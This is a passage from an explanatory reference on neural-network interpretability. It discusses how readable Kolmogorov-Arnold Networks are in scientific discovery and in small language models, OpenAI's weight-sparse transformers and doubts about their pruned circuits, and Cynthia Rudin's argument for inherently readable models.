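For the spaceship, artanh 0.5 is 0.549. Twice that is 1.099, and tanh 1.099 is 0.8. (The paper prints "arctan", the ordinary inverse tangent, by mistake. That would give 0.73.)

Liu and colleagues suggest that someone who had never heard of rapidity could discover it from a KAN. This is possible, but their result doesn't show that the network had learned the rapidity formula. The formula needs only one hidden node, whereas the pruned network had two, so it may have used some other approximation. To find out, one would have to check whether the network's curves match artanh and tanh. Liu and colleagues also noticed that pruned KANs were usually smaller than the ones they designed by hand. They warned that this could make pruned KANs harder to interpret, because the information is packed into less space than people are used to.

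### What KAN 2.0 changed

The most visible addition in *KAN 2.0* is a node that multiplies. Some nodes still add up their incoming curves, while others multiply two such sums. After training on xy, the new network used one multiplication node and all its curves were straight lines, so a reader can understand it without recognising an algebraic identity.

*KAN 2.0* also replaces the measure of a curve's importance. The size of a curve says nothing about whether later layers use it. The new score starts from the output, which gets a score of 1, and works backwards:

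score of a curve = score of the node it enters × (spread of the curve's values / spread of the node's values)

The spread is the standard deviation over the data, and a node's score is the sum of the scores of the curves that leave it. If a large curve enters a hidden node whose only outgoing curve is flat, the flat curve has no spread, so it scores 0, and so do the node and the large curve. Under the old measure, the large curve might have ranked as the most important in its layer. In a test on (x₁² + x₂²)² + (x₃² + x₄²)², where all four inputs matter equally, the new scores were equal, while the old measure ranked x₃ and x₄ above the others.

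Not every system has a neat formula, as *KAN 2.0* acknowledges, especially in chemistry and biology. It may still be useful to know which inputs work together, and the paper provides tests for this. If f is a sum of one function of x and another function of y, the effect of changing x doesn't depend on y. In terms of derivatives,

∂²f / ∂x∂y = 0

The software checks for a product instead of a sum by applying the same test to log |f|. Alice's function passes this test because its logarithm is sin(πx) + y². Before naming any curves, she could have learned that her function is a product of one part that depends on x and one that depends on y.

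Another test checks for inputs that affect the output only through some combination, as x₁ and x₂ do in a function of x₁² + x₂². The software repeats such tests on larger and larger groups of inputs to draw a tree of how they combine. In two small examples, it drew the correct tree for both a fully trained KAN and a fully trained MLP.

The tests also work on MLPs, which makes them more widely useful but shows their limits as explanations of a network. They use only the outputs and how these change with the inputs, so they describe the function the network computes, not how it computes it. They can also mislead if the network's output has tiny ripples. A ripple of 0.01 · sin(100x) changes the output by at most 0.01 but can change the second derivative by as much as 100. According to *KAN 2.0*, the results can depend on the random starting weights and on how small a derivative must be to count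 as zero.

Scientists can also put what they already know into a KAN. A compiler turns a formula into a KAN that computes it exactly, which it did for all 120 formulas in a standard collection, and training can then adjust the curves to fit data. In one example, the KAN started as the textbook formula for kinetic energy, ½v² for a mass of 1, and was trained on data from a particle moving near the speed of light. The curve moved away from the parabola, as it should. The software couldn't identify the new curve, 1/√(1 − v²) − 1, because it searched only for simple functions and this one combines several. The researchers had to guess that the first step was squaring and use a second small KAN to find the rest.

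*KAN 2.0* saves a copy of the network at each stage, so a user can go back and try a different simplification. The researchers demonstrate this with the formula for relativistic mass, m = m₀/√(1 − (v/c)²), where m₀ is the mass at rest and c is the speed of light. They gave the KAN two extra inputs that physicists often use, β = v/c and γ = 1/√(1 − β²). With these inputs, the formula is just m₀γ, but the trained network used both β and γ. When the researchers removed γ and retrained, the error was 6.5 × 10⁻⁴. They then went back and removed β instead, which gave an error of 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ with the same number of curves, so they kept γ. The two options would be much harder to tell apart using data from slow objects, because γ is then almost exactly 1 + β²/2. At a tenth of the speed of light, these two expressions differ by only about 0.00004.

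## How well the formulas read from KANs hold up

Researchers knew most of the formulas in the previous section before they trained a KAN on them. A scientist would want to use a KAN to find formulas that nobody knows yet. Liu and colleagues tried this on two research problems, one from mathematics and one from physics, though in both cases they knew earlier researchers' results.

### Knots

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space. Two knots are the same if you can bend one into the other without cutting it. Mathematicians tell knots apart by invariants, quantities that stay the same when you bend the loop. A team at Google DeepMind had trained an MLP to predict one invariant, the signature, from 17 others. They used gradients, as in a saliency map, to find the inputs that mattered most. Mathematicians then used this result to find and prove a new theorem.

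Liu and colleagues gave the same task to a [17,1,14] KAN, with one output for each possible signature. It had 31 curves and about 200 coefficients, and it was right for 81.6% of new knots. DeepMind's MLP had about 300,000 weights and was right for 78.0%. But that MLP was much larger than the task required. Soon after the first version of the KAN paper appeared, a group at Georgia Tech found that an MLP with 60 parameters reaches 80%.

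The KAN was still easy to read. The software draws weak curves faintly, so μᵣ, μᵢ and λ stood out, with μᵣ mattering most. DeepMind had found that μᵢ mattered most. When Liu and colleagues trained KANs on one input at a time, μᵣ gave 65.0% accuracy and μᵢ gave 43.8%. That favours their ranking but isn't conclusive, because an input can matter mainly in combination with another, as in XOR, where neither input is useful alone.

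They also trained KANs on the three inputs and turned them into formulas.

| Source | Formula for the signature | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | λμᵣ / (μᵣ² + μᵢ²) | 83.1% |
| [3,1] KAN | A short sum of named functions | 62.6% |
| [3,2,1] KAN | Nested exponentials, with a sine, a tangent and an arctangent | 84.0% |
| [3,2,1] KAN, refitted as a fraction | 4.76λμᵣ / (6.05μᵣ² + 3.54μᵢ² + 3.09μᵢ) | 82.8% |

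The most accurate formula gives almost the same values as the mathematicians' formula, but nobody would recognise it. The last formula is much closer in form, but to get it Liu and colleagues assumed that the answer was one polynomial divided by another, which is easier to guess after seeing the answer. Another KAN formula left out μᵢ completely and was still 77.8% accurate, so they could not have worked out from accuracy alone which inputs belong in the law.

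In a second experiment, they didn't choose an output in advance. They trained KANs to distinguish real knots from fake ones, which they made by shuffling each invariant among the knots. They fixed the last curve as a narrow peak at zero, so the curves before it had to add up to about zero for real knots. In one result, three of these curves looked like logarithms:

−log V + log μᵣ + log λ = 0

This means that V = μᵣλ, where V is an invariant called the cusp volume. That is true by definition, but the network had not been given the definition.

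Liu and colleagues trained 200 networks this way, using 100 random seeds (the numbers that fix a network's starting weights) at each of two penalty strengths. The networks fell into three groups, each with a different relation between invariants, so someone who trained only one network would have missed two of the relations. All three were already known, and Liu and colleagues wrote that they had "not discovered anything new yet".

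### Electrons that stop moving

The physics problem was Anderson localisation, in which disorder in a material traps electrons and stops them from carrying current. In some models, electrons are trapped at some energies and free to spread at others. Liu and colleagues wanted a formula for the boundary between the two. They used three models whose boundaries physicists had already worked out, simulated many electron states and trained KANs to classify them as trapped or free.

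For one model, the correct boundary is

αE + 2λ − 2 = 0

where E is the energy and α and λ are settings of the model. After training, most of the KAN's curves looked like straight lines or parabolas, so the researchers allowed only those two. The software then produced a formula with 99.0% accuracy:

1.52E² + 21.06αE + 0.66E + 3.55α² + 0.91α + 45.13λ − 54.45 = 0

Liu and colleagues suggest that a user could get close to the true answer by dropping the small terms and rounding the rest. Dividing by 21.06 and dropping the small terms gives αE + 2.14λ − 2.59 = 0. The first two terms are about right, but −2.59 rounds to −3, whereas the true value is −2. When α and E are both zero, the true boundary is at λ = 1, while the full KAN formula puts it at 1.21. A classifier can be right 99% of the time and still have the boundary slightly wrong, because most examples are not close to it.

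The hardest of the three models has the boundary

E + exp(p) − λ cosh p = 0

where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine. The automatic procedure gave a tangle of nested functions with 97.1% accuracy. The researchers then described how a user could simplify it by hand. If the user guessed that p enters through cosh, the accuracy was about 97%, and if the user chose parabolas instead, it was 95.4%. Even with the correct guess, the formula squared a bracket whose contents nearly cancel and multiplied it by 2,572. It is hard to see how someone would get from there to the true formula without knowing it.

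For the remaining model, Liu and colleagues supplied even more themselves. They fixed the last curve and made the curve for λ a straight line, so the KAN had only one curve to learn. It learned that curve well, but the difficult part was deciding what to fix, which Liu and colleagues had already done.

### Comparisons with MLPs

Liu and colleagues also compared KANs and MLPs on 27 formulas from Feynman's textbooks. For each formula, they tried several depths and three random seeds and reported the best result. The two kinds of network performed about equally on average. An MLP had the lowest error on nine formulas, including the one for adding velocities. A KAN had the lowest error on the other 18, but KANs had more chances because they were tested in three versions (designed by hand, pruned and unpruned).

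The best KAN beat the best MLP on each of 15 special functions from mathematics and physics, such as Bessel functions. Liu and colleagues suspected that the Feynman formulas were too smooth and simple for KANs to show an advantage, whereas special functions often oscillate.

These tests all used data from exact mathematical functions, which suit KANs. Later in 2024, *KAN or MLP: A Fairer Comparison*, by Yu, Yu and Wang, compared KANs and MLPs matched by number of parameters and amount of computation. MLPs generally did better at ordinary machine learning, image recognition, audio and text tasks, and KANs did better only at representing formulas. Even that advantage seems to have come mainly from the splines, because an MLP with spline activation functions matched or beat the KAN.

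That result is two years old, and researchers have since built many other KANs, some with waves or wavelets in place of splines. *Symbolic--KAN* (2026) cites studies in which such variants were more accurate than MLPs at regression, classification and solving physical equations. But it also warns that a deep KAN written out as a formula can be as opaque as an MLP, which matters more than a small difference in accuracy to someone who wants an explanation.

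### Good predictions from meaningless curves

A KAN can predict well even if its curves correspond to no meaningful function, because a later layer can undo the distortions of an earlier one. For example, the simplest way for a network with one input, one hidden node and one output to compute x² is a straight line followed by a parabola. But the first curve could also be a lumpy one that sends 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 0, 3, 3.5 and 8, as long as the second curve sends those values to 0, 1, 4 and 9.

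| x | Hidden node, simple version | Hidden node, lumpy version | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 9 |

The second curve only has to send 3 to 1, 3.5 to 4 and 8 to 9. Any first curve that gives each input a different value will work if the second curve compensates. Someone who plotted the lumpy version would see two odd shapes, neither of them a parabola.

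With more hidden nodes, distortions can also cancel each other. Suppose the target is sin(πx) + y², and w(x) is any curve. One hidden node could compute y² + w(x) and another sin(πx) − w(x). Adding the two cancels w(x) and gives the target. The penalties on large curves discourage this but don't rule it out.

The plots are still faithful, since they show the curves the network uses. But those curves are only one of many ways to split up a function, and little in training favours the one a scientist would recognise.

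*Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) shows this with sin(x)/x. The researchers trained KANs that could multiply two curves, so the obvious solution was a sine times 1/x. All five networks were accurate, with a mean squared error of about a millionth or less, but none of their ten curves was close to a sine or 1/x. The product is still sin(x)/x if one curve is sin(x) times some other function and the second is 1/x divided by that function.

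The paper also introduces symbolic fidelity, a measure of how common the problem is. It is the percentage of curves, among those that noticeably affect the network, that a sum of a few named functions can match within a set tolerance. The researchers trained ordinary KANs on four sets of real measurements and tried to match each curve with a single line, parabola or sine, allowing an error of at most 1% of the curve's spread. The typical score was 0% on three of the data sets and 10.5% on the other. A curve that fails can't go into a short formula, but it may still be meaningful, since nature may contain curves that have no name.

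### Testing each function in the whole network

Even a curve that resembles a named function can be hard to identify. Between −0.5 and 0.5, cos x and 1 − x²/2 differ by at most 0.003, but at x = 3 cos x is about −1 and 1 − x²/2 is −3.5. If the values entering a curve cover only the narrow range, the choice between the two may depend on small chance variations in training. The usual software also fits a function to each curve without checking how the choice affects the rest of the network.

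*In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) chooses each function by its effect on the whole network:

1. Pick the most important curve that is still a spline.
2. Replace it with a candidate function and train the whole network for 100 steps.
3. Record the network's error, then restore the network.
4. Repeat this for all 25 functions on the list and keep the one with the lowest error.
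5. Move on to the next curve.

For a network with ten curves, this takes 25,000 training steps, compared with 200 for each ordinary stage of training. The extra steps also let the other curves adjust to each choice.

The researchers tested this on ten Feynman formulas, varying the network's width, the penalty strength and the amount of pruning. Some networks used splines and others bell-shaped bumps. Choosing functions in the whole network gave the lowest typical error on seven of the ten formulas. The biggest improvement was for friction, F = μN, where the typical squared error fell from 9.49 to 0.02. On the other three formulas, fitting the curves separately worked best, provided the network used bumps.

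They also repeated one setup with three random seeds, which changed both the starting weights and the split between training and test data. These are the average squared errors for the spline networks, with standard deviations.

| Formula | Curves fitted separately | Functions tested in the whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | 107 ± 143 | 0.072 ± 0.023 |
| Kinetic energy in three dimensions | 1,310 ± 2,210 | 0.74 ± 0.39 |
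| Relativistic mass | 0.061 ± 0.014 | 0.0026 ± 0.0025 |

When the standard deviation is larger than the average, as in the first two rows of the middle column, at least one seed must have given a very poor result. A scientist who used only that seed might conclude that the data contained no simple law.

The new method is clearly more stable in this sense, but three seeds is a small sample, and the table shows only prediction error. Two formulas can have nearly the same error and still express different laws, as the knot study showed. The researchers looked at the recovered formulas but didn't score whether different seeds produced the same formula, or whether it was the true one, which they list as future work.

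### Named functions from the start

In S2KAN, the method from *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, each curve starts as a sum of several named functions and a spline. Each term has a gate that training can open or close. Closing all of a curve's gates removes the curve, so training also simplifies the network's shape.

The training objective charges for every open gate:

½ log(squared error) + β · k · log(n) / 2n

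Here n is the number of training examples, k is the expected number of parameters in use and β sets the strength of the penalty on parameters. A named function counts as one parameter and a spline as 15. With 800 examples and β = 1, adding a named function is worthwhile if it reduces the squared error by about 0.8%. A spline, which the network can still use for a shape that isn't on the list, has to reduce it by about 12%.

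The researchers trained 30 networks of each kind on each set of real measurements, using ten ways of splitting the data and three seeds for each split. The table gives medians. A curve counts as readable here if one or two named functions can match it to within 10% of its spread.

| Data | Variation explained: KAN / S2KAN | Curves in use: KAN / S2KAN | Readable curves: KAN / S2KAN |
|---|---|---|---|
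| Noise from an aircraft wing section | 91.1% / 91.2% | 30 / 26 | 39% / 84% |
| Strength of concrete | 91.5% / 89.4% | 448 / 61 | 62% / 90% |
| Output of a power plant | 93.2% / 93.7% | 25 / 16 | 51% / 93% |
| Temperature at which a material superconducts | 69.6% / 68.2% | 30 / 16 | 19% / 56% |

S2KAN produced much more readable curves with little or no loss of accuracy. Part of the advantage is built in, since the functions used to judge the curves were also available during training. Using gates on splines alone didn't help, and gave larger errors and far fewer readable curves than S2KAN on all four data sets.

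Some evidence also suggests that the simpler networks behave more sensibly. Concrete normally gets stronger as it ages. When the researchers changed only the age in 181 concrete recipes, ordinary KANs predicted a noticeable loss of strength at some point for 63.5% of the recipes, and S2KAN for 8.8%. S2KAN's average error was slightly larger, so a comparison based on accuracy alone would have favoured the ordinary KANs. But the two kinds of network also had different training objectives, so S2KAN's more sensible predictions may not come from the named functions.

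However, a readable curve need not be a law. In one S2KAN, the part that contributed most to the increase in strength combined a straight line in the logarithm of age with two waves. Concrete does not get stronger and weaker in cycles, so the waves only bend the line to fit the data over the ages it covers, and they could give absurd predictions for older concrete. The researchers had also supplied the logarithm of age as an input because engineers already knew it was useful.

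Using fewer parameters can also make a KAN miss essential features of the data. In a simulated ecosystem of three species with chaotic population changes, S2KAN with β = 1 had about five times the error of an ordinary KAN, and the typical network no longer behaved chaotically. A weaker penalty mostly fixed this, though not for every seed. Ordinary KANs fitted data from sin(x²)cos(x) − 1 almost perfectly, but with the largest of three network shapes, the typical S2KAN explained only 80% of the variation, and the middle half of the ten seeds ranged from 27% to 92%.

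The researchers also repeated the sin(x)/x experiment with S2KAN after removing 1/x from its list of functions. In three of five seeds, one curve was a sine or nearly one, and the other was a spline that matched 1/x almost exactly. Someone who plotted that spline could have recognized 1/x as the missing function. The other two networks were accurate but had more complicated curves. When the researchers made the penalty 30 times stronger, those two networks turned off both splines and failed.

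*Symbolic--KAN* goes further by reducing each unit to a single function. A unit forms a weighted sum of its inputs, as an MLP neuron does, then applies a mixture of named functions. Training gradually narrows the mixture to one function and can switch off unneeded units. For x², the network correctly kept one straight line and one parabola.

A harder target was

sin(3x)/(1 + x²) + 0.4 cos(5x)

The network's error was about 0.8%, and its functions included a sine, a cosine and 1/(1 + x²). The paper treats this as a sign that the network had captured the main parts of the formula. But the network applied 1/(1 + x²) in its last layer to a combination of sines, and never to x itself, so its formula only approximates the original.

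The paper also tests the method on an oscillating system, but there the researchers assumed they knew the form of the equations. The network learned the system's path over time, and training estimated three unknown constants. This is useful when a scientist already has a theory, but it is much easier than discovering the equations.

### When there are too many curves to read

Named functions make individual curves readable, but a reader still has to work out how they combine. The concrete network had only 13 inputs, yet 61 curves remained after S2KAN had removed most of them. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* acknowledges that a network with perfect symbolic fidelity can still produce an unwieldy formula.

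The problem gets worse with data such as brain scans, which can have thousands of inputs. Before pruning, a KAN with 5,000 inputs has at least 5,000 curves in its first layer, and a formula that long would be impractical to read. A person could still rank the inputs by the strength of their curves, as Liu and colleagues did to reduce the 17 knot invariants to three. For a brain scan, this would give a map of the important regions. Like a heat map, it would not show how the network uses the information from those regions.

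## Reading a trained network compared with building a readable one

Researchers who take a trained network apart have to explain whatever training produced, while those who build a KAN can keep it small and choose inputs that have names. The two groups have mostly worked on different problems, but we can ask the same questions about both approaches.

| | Reading a trained network | Building a KAN |
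|---|---|---|
| Basic part | A neuron, a learned feature or a piece of the weights, chosen after training | A curve on one connection |
| What the inputs mean | Text or pixels at first, then internal numbers that researchers have to label | Usually measured quantities at first, then sums of curves |
| Form of the explanation | An algorithm, a graph of labelled features or a sentence | Plots or a formula |
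| Cost in accuracy | None for the network itself, but the explanation leaves things out | Little or none on formulas, often some on images and text |
| Cost in computing | Many extra runs, or training a second network such as a transcoder | Training typically takes ten times as long as for an MLP |
| Largest network so far | Commercial language models, explained in part | A few dozen curves at most, if the result is to be a readable formula |

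Much of the contrast comes from size. Nanda and colleagues explained a tiny network almost completely, and a large KAN is hard to read. A fair comparison would use networks of the same size on the same task. Some networks can also be converted from one kind into the other.

### The same functions in different parameters

Schoots, Villani and uit de Bos (2025), in *Relating Piecewise Linear Kolmogorov Arnold Networks to ReLU Networks*, give an exact recipe for KANs whose curves consist of straight pieces. Start with the slope of the first piece, then add a ReLU at each corner to change the slope by the right amount. If the first piece passes through the origin, the slopes are a₁, a₂ and a₃, and the corners are at b₁ and b₂, the curve is

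φ(x) = a₁x + (a₂ − a₁) · ReLU(x − b₁) + (a₃ − a₂) · ReLU(x − b₂)

The small KAN for XOR makes a good example. It adds its two inputs to get s, and its last curve rises with slope 1 until s = 1 and then falls with slope −1. The recipe gives

φ(s) = s − 2 · ReLU(s − 1)

Since s is never negative here, it equals ReLU(s), so the KAN computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is the counting network from the start of this reference. The plot of the curve and the two hidden neurons describe the same calculation, though some people will find the plot easier to understand and others the neurons.

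The opposite conversion is simpler. A weight is a straight line through zero, which is one of the shapes a KAN's curve can take, and each neuron's ReLU can become part of the curves that leave it. Schoots and colleagues suggest that people could train an ordinary ReLU network, convert it and benefit from the KAN's readability. This seems unlikely to help much, because every converted curve is a straight line or has a single bend, so its plot shows little that the weight didn't.

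Smoother curves need a different kind of neuron. *On the expressiveness and spectral bias of KANs* (Wang, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) proves that an MLP can exactly reproduce a KAN with cubic splines if its neurons cube the output of the ReLU. The proof doesn't cover the fixed curve x/(1 + e⁻ˣ) that Liu and colleagues add to each spline. That curve isn't made of polynomials, so an MLP of this type can only approximate a standard KAN.

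Equivalent networks can also differ greatly in size. A KAN has 100 curves between two layers of ten nodes. If each is a cubic spline with five intervals, the construction by Wang and colleagues needs 12 neurons per curve, or 1,200 in all. Few of these neurons need to be connected to each other. One can therefore think of a KAN as a very wide MLP in which most of the weights are fixed at zero.

The numbers that describe a curve also differ. *Leveraging KANs for Expedient Training of Multichannel MLPs* (Actor, Southworth and colleagues, 2025) shows that the ReLU weights and the spline coefficients can each be calculated from the other, so both sets contain the same information. But the spline coefficients are easier to read. For a curve with corners at whole numbers, they are its heights at the corners, so one can raise the curve by 0.1 at x = 1, without moving the other corners, by changing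 one coefficient. The ReLU weights are changes in slope, so the same edit requires adding 0.1 at x = 0, subtracting 0.2 at x = 1 and adding 0.1 at x = 2. Making only the first of these changes would raise the curve by 1 at x = 10.

The choice of parameters also affects training, because gradient descent takes different steps. MLPs tend to learn slow waves before fast ones, and Wang and colleagues found that this tendency is much weaker in KANs. This helps KANs learn formulas that oscillate, but it also makes them more likely to fit noise. Two networks that can represent the same functions may therefore learn different ones from the same data.

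In the blog post *Philosophical thoughts on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, one of KAN's designers accepts that MLPs and KANs can express the same functions, but argues that calling them the same for that reason is like calling a person and a cup the same because both are made of atoms. An MLP combines simple units in complicated ways, while a KAN combines complicated units in simple ways. This describes a small, pruned KAN well, but in a large KAN both the units and their combinations are complicated.

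So a KAN is easier to read when its curves are stored in a convenient form, pruning has removed most of them, and the network was small to begin with. Its readability doesn't come from computing something an MLP can't, and sparsity and small size would make an MLP easier to read too.

### KAN layers in language models

Suppose a language model's residual stream has 4,096 entries and each MLP has 16,384 hidden neurons. A KAN layer that connected the two would have

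4,096 × 16,384 = 67,108,864 curves

Looking at each plot for one second would take more than two years without a break. Every block of the model would also need a second layer of the same size to get back to 4,096 entries.

With eight coefficients per curve, this one layer stores 537 million numbers, compared with 67 million weights in an ordinary layer. *MetaCluster* (2025) attributes the slow adoption of KANs in large models to this memory use. *FlashKAT* (2025) says that splines are poorly suited to graphics chips and that large KANs can be unstable during training.

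Even someone who looked at all the plots would not know what their horizontal axes meant. A physicist knows what the inputs u and v mean in the formula for adding velocities. Here, each input is one entry of the residual stream, which need not mean anything by itself, so learning that a curve is a perfect parabola in entry 1,207 would explain very little.

Alves and Vicente (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, tested how readable such curves are in a much smaller model, with six layers and about 10 million parameters, trained on 60,000 short exchanges written in the character of a fish. They replaced each MLP with a KAN and examined all 884,736 curves. Only 0.4% were effectively inactive, and 87.8% were clearly not straight lines. Removing the weakest 20% to 25% barely reduced accuracy but still left more than 660,000 curves. An ordinary MLP tolerated a similar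 amount of pruning.

Alves and Vicente took the 50 most active curves in each layer and tried to match each to one of six simple functions, such as a line, a cubic or a sigmoid. They matched 93% of the curves when the splines had two intervals, but far fewer when the splines had more intervals.

| Intervals per curve | Strongest curves that matched a simple function | Loss on new text |
|---|---|---|
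| 2 | 97% | 0.288 |
| 5 | 18.7% | 0.312 |
| 10 | 13.3% | 0.371 |

The 97% comes from a separate run. With two intervals, every curve is a mixture of the same six shapes, so it can't be very complicated. Even before training, about 63% of the strongest curves matched a function on the list. Training made them simpler, but much of the simplicity comes from the coarse grid. Finer grids didn't improve the predictions here, though a larger model on harder text might need them.

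Alves and Vicente tested whether KAN layers make better language models. They trained several designs on about 10 million words, mostly speech, and measured how often each preferred the grammatical sentence in 59,875 pairs. The ordinary MLP was right 62.4% of the time and the best KAN variant 63.1%. On a supplementary test, the MLP did slightly better.

But the KAN variants that kept up with the MLP used ordinary weights and shared each adjustable curve among a group of neurons. They therefore had few separate curves and were closer to MLPs with adjustable activation functions than to the KANs of the previous two sections. The model with a separate spline on every connection, which was the easiest to inspect, scored about 59% on a shorter version of the test, compared with about 63% for the MLP.

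The shared-curve variants had problems at larger sizes too. With 286 million parameters, the better of two such models was clearly worse than an MLP after the same number of training steps. This was a single run, and the gap might have narrowed with longer training. The variants' layers were also 4.5 to 5.5 times slower than MLP layers on an Nvidia chip, even though they needed nearly the same number of operations.

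Adler, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, report a better result on simple children's stories, where their KAN transformer predicted text about as well as a model based on GPT-2. They could also find and edit the polynomials that affected the sentiment of its output. Although the model was designed to be readable, they still needed sparse autoencoders, a tool for reading ordinary networks, to find these polynomials. They trained the autoencoders on the model's activations and traced the resulting features back to the polynomials.

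### Transformers with few connections

If a KAN is a wide network with most of its connections missing, one could also remove connections from a transformer without adding a KAN's curves. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), aiming to give each neuron few enough connections for a person to follow.

They trained their models on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until the sparsest models had only about one in 1,000 left. They also set about three quarters of the activations to zero at each point where one part of the model passes information to another.

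To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed everything else at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well.

One circuit determines whether a string of text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and nine connections.

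1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, and copies the value of the second.
3. If the copied value is positive, the model closes the string with a double mark, and if it is negative, with a single one.

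The circuit can do the task without the rest of the model, and the model fails without the circuit.

A circuit for closing lists is even better evidence, because Gao and colleagues used it to predict a mistake. A list inside another list needs two closing brackets. The circuit detects opening brackets and averages this signal over the preceding text, and a high average indicates a list inside a list. But the average falls as the text gets longer, so the model should close a very long nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

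These were favourable cases, since Gao and colleagues chose three apparently simple tasks for close study and spent about a day on each. They also simplified the list circuit by hand. Its main parts had 283 connections to the rest of the model, so they thought the circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance.

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of the same ability, partly because graphics chips are built to multiply large, full tables of numbers, and a sparse model's few nonzero weights are scattered. At a fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and is more capable, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, *Understanding AI from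 the Inside* still described this as a challenge.

### Are the small circuits real?

A later replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, also found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. But it raised doubts about the pruning method that extracts them, because pruning can assemble a circuit for a task the model was never trained to do. One test required the circuit to answer "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, which makes no sense as English. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about ten nodes.

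Some nodes also did different jobs before and after pruning. In another task, which involved choosing the right pronoun, the author pruned the model using sentences about a man and a woman. When a sentence instead mentioned two people of the same gender, the full model chose correctly 81% of the time, but many of the pruned circuits almost always failed. They had apparently relied on the wrong person's name and picked the opposite gender, which gives the right answer when the sentence mentions a man and a woman.

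The replication mostly set removed nodes to zero instead of their average, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Its author blames the pruning method and says the results aren't evidence against sparse training itself.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time, rather than pruning for a task, and recorded where in a collection of text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight mattered, such as "after a verb of speaking". They counted the weight as interpretable if the rule held up on ten new samples of text.

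| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, trained on code | 15% |
| Sparse model, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model | 0.4% |

The two story models have the same design, so this is good evidence that sparsity helps. But at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had no reliable rule. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, so someone would still have to work out what the weight does. Dense models can still have readable parts despite their low figures, since a neuron, such as the one for Colorado, can have a clear role even if none of its individual weights does.

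### Linking a sparse model to a dense one

Understanding a new sparse model isn't enough to explain an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a "bridge" between them before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. Training rewards both accurate translations and good predictions when the computation starts in one model and finishes in the other, so the two have to work in compatible ways at every layer.

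Once the models are linked, a researcher can find a readable part in the sparse one and test whether the dense one uses the same information. Gao and colleagues took a prompt with a double quotation mark and changed one sparse activation to the value it would have for a single mark. They translated the change through the bridge and added it to the dense model's activations, which made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect.

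This shows that the dense model uses information like that in the sparse one, but not that it has the same circuit. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. They suggest training a linked sparse model only on a narrow set of important cases, such as deception or refusals, which would take far less compute than covering everything a large model does. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes two ways forward: extracting sparse circuits from existing models and finding more efficient ways to train readable ones.

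### Rudin's case for readable models

In KANs and sparse transformers, people still have to work out what the intermediate values mean. A concept-bottleneck model avoids this by predicting concepts that people have chosen and basing its answer only on those. For example, it might estimate a bird's wing colour and beak shape and use them to name the species. A person can check or correct the estimates. But someone has to choose the concepts and usually label many examples, and the part that estimates the concepts from the photograph is normally an ordinary neural network.

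Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has argued since 2019 that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes, which are models too complicated for anyone to follow. An explanation simpler than the model must be wrong in some cases, because if it were right in every case, one could use it and discard the model.

In an August 2026 interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (Scallan, 2026), Rudin again disputed the claim that readable models are less accurate. Rudin said that for many loan decisions, crime predictions and health care problems, the data are too noisy to support a complicated model. Rudin and colleagues have proved that, under fairly general conditions, simple models perform as well as complex ones when there is noise.

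To see roughly why, suppose luck plays such a large part in whether people repay loans that even the best possible rule is right only 70% of the time. In a test on 1,000 loans, a model's score would typically vary by about 1.5 percentage points by chance, so a short rule that is right 69.5% of the time would be practically indistinguishable from the best one. Many different models would do about equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The more such models there are, the more likely it is that at least one is simple.

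Readable models can even be more accurate, because people can find mistakes in them. Rudin used a black box to decide which parts of New York's power grid needed repair, and its suggestions made no sense. When Rudin switched to very simple models, the engineers could see what was wrong with the models and the data, and the results became better than the black box's. This is only one case, and the records were unusually messy, some dating from the 1880s. S2KAN, from the previous section, fits the argument fairly well, since its simpler networks lost little or no accuracy on real measurements.

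The usual reply is that nobody has built a readable model that handles language or images as well as an ordinary neural network. The evidence in this section supports that reply, because the most readable KAN language model was less accurate and sparse transformers needed at least 100 times as much compute to match ordinary ones. Rudin's argument from noise is also hard to apply to language and images. A loan application already contains named quantities such as income and debt, whereas a single pixel means almost nothing. Language models have kept improving as they got larger, which suggests that text contains enough regularity to support a complicated model.

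A readable language model may still be possible, but Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, as Lillicrap and Kording suspected in 2019.

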